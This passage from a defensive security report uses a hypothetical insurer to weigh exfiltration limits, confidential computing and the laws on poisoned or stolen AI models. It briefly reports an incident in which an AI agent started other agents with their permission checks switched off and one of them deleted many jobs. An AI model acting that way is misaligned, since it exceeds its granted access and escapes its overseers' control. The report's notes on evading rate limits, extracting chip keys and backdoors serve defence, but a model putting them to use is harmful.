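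Brown and colleagues also estimate a thief's chance of success. If the defender has a probability p of noticing the theft on any given day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 5% and the limit is 1 megabit per second, a thief copying four terabytes of weights would have almost no chance, but compressing them by a factor of 16 would raise the chance to about 30%. A thief copying Tarnbrook's claims would succeed about 93% of the time.

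To make stealing the claims take 30 days, Tarnbrook would have to limit the connection to about 46 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem. If the thief compressed the claims first, the limit would have to be even lower. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text is much easier to compress than weights, so an AI company can set a tight limit and still send its customers their text. But when a company's valuable data is itself text, a thief can also compress it and get it out faster.

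#### Where a small limit still works

A single size limit on everything that leaves Tarnbrook's training machines would not protect the claims dataset, because any limit high enough to let a finished model out would let the dataset out too. A model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, slightly more than the dataset.

But the model only needs to go to the registry. If Tarnbrook allows large transfers only there, the job's remaining output is progress reports and error messages, perhaps 10 megabytes a day. With a daily cap at that level, copying all the claims would take 1,500 days, or about four years. A thief could still take roughly 270 claims a day, but Tarnbrook would have time to detect the theft before all the claims were gone.

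*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) combines rate limits with content quotas and enforced formats. Tarnbrook could accept progress reports only as numbers in fixed columns, which would leave much less room for a claim letter. The paper also recommends that every message leaving a server answer an incoming request. This rule would suit Tarnbrook's serving machines, which have no need to send unprompted messages.

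### Confidential computing

Network limits don't protect Tarnbrook from the people who run the network. Tarnbrook trains on rented machines, and an administrator at the rental company might be able to read the claims from a machine's memory. AI developers face the same problem. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critic's post, argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage must cover teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run its models in their clouds.

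Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or crossing a network, but a computer has to decrypt the data to calculate with it. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that running a model requires full access to the weights, inputs and outputs. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted everywhere except in a protected area of the processor, like those that can attest to training records. It expanded from main processors to graphics chips in 2023, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by elsiejang1.

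According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the technology protects against an administrator who reads the machine's memory and an attacker who copies unencrypted weights from a disk. More generally, it is meant to protect against anyone with privileged access to the data centre.

#### How the key is released

In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard for weights that leave their builder's own servers. Despite the name, it is concerned with the conditions for decrypting a model rather than a list of file hashes. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how it works:

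1. The builder encrypts the weights and signs the conditions that a machine must meet to decrypt them.
2. The program that will run the model asks a key broker, the server that controls the decryption key, for a challenge that works only once.
3. The main processor produces signed evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a temporary key. The graphics chip does the same if the conditions require it.
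4. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is fresh.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise the program gets no key.

The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing evidence from an earlier launch. The builder can also withdraw access later, but can't recover decrypted weights that someone has already copied.

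Tarnbrook could similarly store its claims encrypted and release the key only to a training program its engineers had approved. A thief with a stolen storage password would then get only encrypted files. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* lists what a company needs to run such a system, including a service that checks the evidence and another that holds the keys. If the check fails, the system must not release the key.

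The broker can't detect malicious code in the approved program. A malicious library inside it would also get the key and could hide claims in the finished weights.

#### What the public tests show

OPAQUE published a suite of 91 tests with the standard, and all of them pass. They check the protocol's logic using made-up hardware evidence, and they skip the cryptographic checks on the graphics chip. In the public demonstration, the broker and the protected program run inside one ordinary process with a placeholder key. The tests can show a company that the code follows the protocol, but not whether its machines can protect secrets.

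OPAQUE also says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. This is better evidence that the design works on real equipment, but each company would still need to test the machine it plans to use.

#### Attacks on the chip itself

The system depends on a secret signing key inside the hardware. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and anyone who extracts the key can produce signatures indistinguishable from the chip's. OPAQUE acknowledges this problem and doesn't claim to have solved it.

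The gap matters most in the case OPAQUE describes, where a builder hands its weights to a company that insists on running the model on its own machines. It matters less to Tarnbrook, which rents its machines and worries only about the cloud provider's staff. elsiejang1 warns that protection is only as strong as the least secure chip and data centre in use, so Tarnbrook should also check where its jobs run.

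### What the limits cost researchers

An air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, keeps out thieves but also stops engineers from fetching a library or looking up an error message. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to move its weights to such networks. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run work in them to test how much they would reduce productivity, but its October update gives no figure for the reduction. It plans to deploy isolated systems for running models in the near future.

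Strict limits are easier to apply to running a finished model than to training one, because the software changes less often. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes running models in sealed centres, with links that carry data in only one direction, to withstand attacks by the most capable states. RAND recommends these centres for uses such as national security and emergency response, and acknowledges that limited connectivity and fixed software restrict their use elsewhere. The fixed software would make them unworkable for researchers who rewrite their training code several times a day.

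Isolation should be less of a burden for Tarnbrook than for Anthropic because Tarnbrook's work is much simpler. It trains a few models a year, mostly with the same code. Its engineers could write and debug that code in an open area, with internet access and a small sample of masked claims. Reviewed jobs would then run on the full dataset in a closed area.

Debugging would be delayed when a job fails only on the full data, because an engineer couldn't open the closed area to look at the claim that caused the problem. Anthropic's procedure for access to model weights would work here. The employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, a second person approves the request, and the access expires automatically. Confidential computing would add another delay, because any change to the approved program changes its measurement, and someone has to approve the new version before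 the broker will release the decryption key.

For Tarnbrook, blocking internet access and restricting destinations are worth these delays, because they protect a small dataset as well as a large model. Confidential computing is harder to justify unless the company has a particular reason to distrust its cloud provider. Tarnbrook could add a general transfer limit last.

Engineers under deadline will ask for exceptions to controls, and controls often fail where exceptions are made. rud.is describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use nobody logged. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletion, and might not have noticed if an agent had copied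 a dataset instead. Tarnbrook should put an expiry date on every exception and keep logging the accounts that have exceptions.

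## What laws and official guidance require

Few laws contain controls as specific as RAND's. Most require an "appropriate" level of security and let each company choose its measures. Some official documents are only advice. In this section's examples, Tarnbrook sells insurance in both the European Union and the United States.

| Rule | Who must follow it | In force in December 2026? | Highest penalty |
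|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security*, from the NSA and partners | Nobody (it is advice) | Not applicable | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, duties on the most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | Yes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that chose to sign it | Yes, but voluntary | None of its own |
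| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products | Only the duty to report, since 11 September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| US Justice Department rule on bulk data | US companies and residents | Yes, since April 2025 | Civil: about $378,000 or twice the value of the deal. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data | Yes | €10 million or 2% of turnover for poor security or a missed notice |
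| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful kind | Yes, since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU fines are normally the higher of the two figures.

### Official advice on signing and tracing data

In May 2025 the NSA issued guidance with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance recommends signed datasets and a signed, append-only provenance database. A training job should check the database's certificate each time it opens the data. If the check fails, the job should stop and the organisation should audit the whole database.

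Companies sometimes have to delete personal data, which is awkward with an add-only database. The agencies accept that old material may need to be deleted. Tarnbrook could keep only hashes in the permanent record and store the claims elsewhere.

The guidance also recommends trusted infrastructure, with protected areas for processing data and a network that doesn't grant access to users or machines just because they are inside it. For large datasets collected from the web, it recommends publishing a hash of every item. Many of these datasets are lists of links, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change the content at those links. The agencies estimate that $60 to $1,000 can buy control of a useful share of such a dataset.

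For downloaded models, the agencies recommend assurances instead of signatures. They say the developer should certify that its training data contained no "known compromised data". Wexcombe could honestly certify this for a poisoned model if nobody had discovered the poisoning. The certificate therefore can't replace a signature, which would at least show that Tarnbrook had received Wexcombe's files.

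The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this would do little against a backdoor.

### Poisoning under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act has the most direct legal wording on poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers of high-risk systems must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, on "pre-trained components used in training" and on confidentiality. Wexcombe's base model would be a pre-trained component, so a provider that never checked where it came from would have trouble defending itself. But the article doesn't mention signatures, hashes or provenance records.

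Article 15 also covers only high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices and assessing risk for life and health insurance, but not handling claims. Article 15 therefore probably does not apply to Tarnbrook's claims model, though it would apply to a model that set the company's life insurance premiums.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, delayed these duties because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules. A company that puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date must comply only if it later significantly changes the design. A system with a poisoned model could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years,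 although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The myctrl.tools compliance guide *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the maximum fine but still has the old starting date. It is hard to predict what would lead to a fine because nobody has settled what counts as appropriate. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) found shortcomings in the relevant article of the Act and hope their analysis will help the people writing the standards.

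### Models inside products

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers only products with a data connection to a device or network, while the AI Act covers AI with or without one, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The product must also be on the EU market as part of a commercial activity. Tarnbrook's claims model never leaves the company, so the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to it. The Act would apply to a vendor that sold claims software containing a model.

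It is less clear whether the Act covers a model on its own. The Act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", and weights are numbers. A Python script in a model's folder is plainly code, and a chat template probably is too. The question matters less once someone builds the model into a product. The law firm CMS argues in *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included* that any business selling such a product under its own name is the manufacturer, even if the model is someone else's. CMS also regards fine-tuning as a strong sign of a "substantial modification", which would make the company that did the fine-tuning responsible as a manufacturer.

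From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have several duties that bear on tampered models:

- They must protect programs, data and settings against unauthorised changes, and report corruption.
- They must exercise due diligence when they use other people's components, including free open-source ones.
- They must distribute updates securely.
- They must keep an inventory of the product's main software components.

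A signature check would be an obvious way to meet the first of these duties, but the Act does not prescribe a method. A high-risk AI product that meets the Act's security requirements, and whose declaration of conformity shows this, will also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

#### Reports within 24 hours

The duty to report began on 11 September 2026 and covers products that were already on sale. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a severe incident or a vulnerability that attackers are using, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident.

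An incident is severe if it could put malicious code into a product or onto a user's systems. The altered extensions in Cursor's cache on 29 October seem to qualify, assuming the Act covers Cursor's editor.

The 24-hour reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide, the European Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty. The official reporting site doesn't record when that happened, so manufacturers need their own dated notes to prove that they reported in time.

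The Act's fines, which CMS puts at up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, don't apply until 11 December 2027. Only the reporting duty and some rules for testing bodies apply earlier. On that wording, a manufacturer that misses a report in December 2026 breaks the law but doesn't yet risk a fine under the Act.

### Sending data to other countries

The US Justice Department's rule (28 CFR Part 202) aims to keep sensitive data about Americans from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It applies above certain quantities, such as health or financial data on more than 10,000 people. Tarnbrook's 400,000 claims, with their medical reports, would probably exceed the threshold for health data.

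The rule's limits depend on the type of deal. A US company may not sell or license such data to a buyer in one of the six countries, or to a company that such a buyer controls. It may hire a supplier or employee in those countries only if it follows CISA's security requirements. If Tarnbrook's labelling firm were Chinese, Tarnbrook would need to meet those requirements before the firm saw any claims. Masking names would not exempt the data, because the rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data.

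The rule doesn't restrict training a model on the data inside the United States. Its restrictions depend on whether someone can extract the data from the model. In one of the rule's examples, a company trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells subscriptions worldwide. If the company knows, or should know, that the chatbot can reproduce the data, selling access to customers in the six countries is a prohibited transfer. In another example, a Chinese-style arrangement of parent and subsidiary uses a licensed algorithm to reach its training data, which the rule treats as evasion.

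Given the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a company that lets outsiders query a model fine-tuned on customers' letters can hardly argue that it had no reason to expect leaks. Testing for leaks and not training on outsiders' queries therefore help the company legally as well as technically. A hacker's theft isn't a deal, so the duties that follow from it come mostly from privacy law.

### When personal data is stolen or altered

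Under the GDPR, Tarnbrook has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, as it would be with stolen medical reports, Tarnbrook must also tell the affected customers without undue delay, unless the stolen files were encrypted and the thief has no key. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so Tarnbrook should check the current text when it writes its incident plan.

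The labelling firm has to notify Tarnbrook, also without undue delay. Fireworks took three days to tell Uber, so Tarnbrook would do better to set a notification deadline in hours in the contract.

Poisoning the claims dataset could also count as a breach, because the GDPR's definition includes unlawful alteration. It could require a notice even if no data left the company, for instance if the altered labels led the model to recommend refusing valid claims. Theft of the model could require one too. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that its status depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If Tarnbrook lost only its weights, it would have to work out what a thief could recover from them, with little time to do so before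 the 72-hour deadline.

Every US state has its own law on notifying people when their personal data is stolen. The deadlines and the kinds of data covered vary, so one theft from Tarnbrook could require dozens of slightly different notices.

### Stolen or altered frontier models

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to protect the models and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the 2026 changes did not delay them.

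Developers can sign the code of practice to show how they comply. Its security chapter commits them to protect unreleased weights against outside criminals and insiders, with measures such as tracking every copy, encrypting the files and checking training data for tampering. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

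California's SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised "modification or transfer". The state can fine a developer for not following its own framework.

The reporting duty in California's SB 53 is much narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the rule would not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's full weights if nobody was hurt. This is a serious gap, because stolen weights might cause harm months later.

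New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered stolen weights if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, so the shorter deadline may not lead to many more theft reports.

None of these rules for frontier models applies to Tarnbrook, which only adapts other companies' models. They still matter indirectly, because Tarnbrook would want to know if someone had altered a base model before release.

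### Does any law forbid unsigned models?

None of these laws forbids a company from deploying an unsigned model, and none will when its delayed parts take effect. A company could still break the law by deploying a tampered model without trying to check it, but the lack of a signature would not be the offence.

Supporters of a ban on unsigned models could point out that "appropriate" security is hard to enforce, while an inspector can check a signature in seconds. Signing costs little but hasn't spread voluntarily to most public models. Other software registries got more signatures by requiring them. A rule would also help buyers who have too little influence to make a publisher sign.

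A ban on unsigned models would not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM, the poisoning at Mitiga's customer or the theft from Hugging Face. A simple signing rule would also be easy to meet without improving security much. Tarnbrook could download an unsigned model from a stranger, sign it itself and comply. If the law required the original publisher's signature instead, Tarnbrook would lose access to most open models, including many good ones from volunteers and universities. Large publishers that already sign their models would gain customers.

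The objections are strong enough to rule out a general ban, but not a narrower duty. Lawmakers could require companies that sell models to sign them and publish the expected signer identity. They could also require companies running high-risk systems to verify the files before every load, against either the publisher's signature or their own record of what they examined. These rules would have caught the contractor who swapped Tarnbrook's weights file, without forcing hobbyists to sign anything.

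The EU may not need a new law to get companies to check model signatures. Standards bodies are still working on the details of the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and cyberresilienceact.eu reported that no standard for the latter had official status by late July 2026. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply. If a standard included signature checks, a company could still use another method, but it would have to show that its method met the legal requirements.
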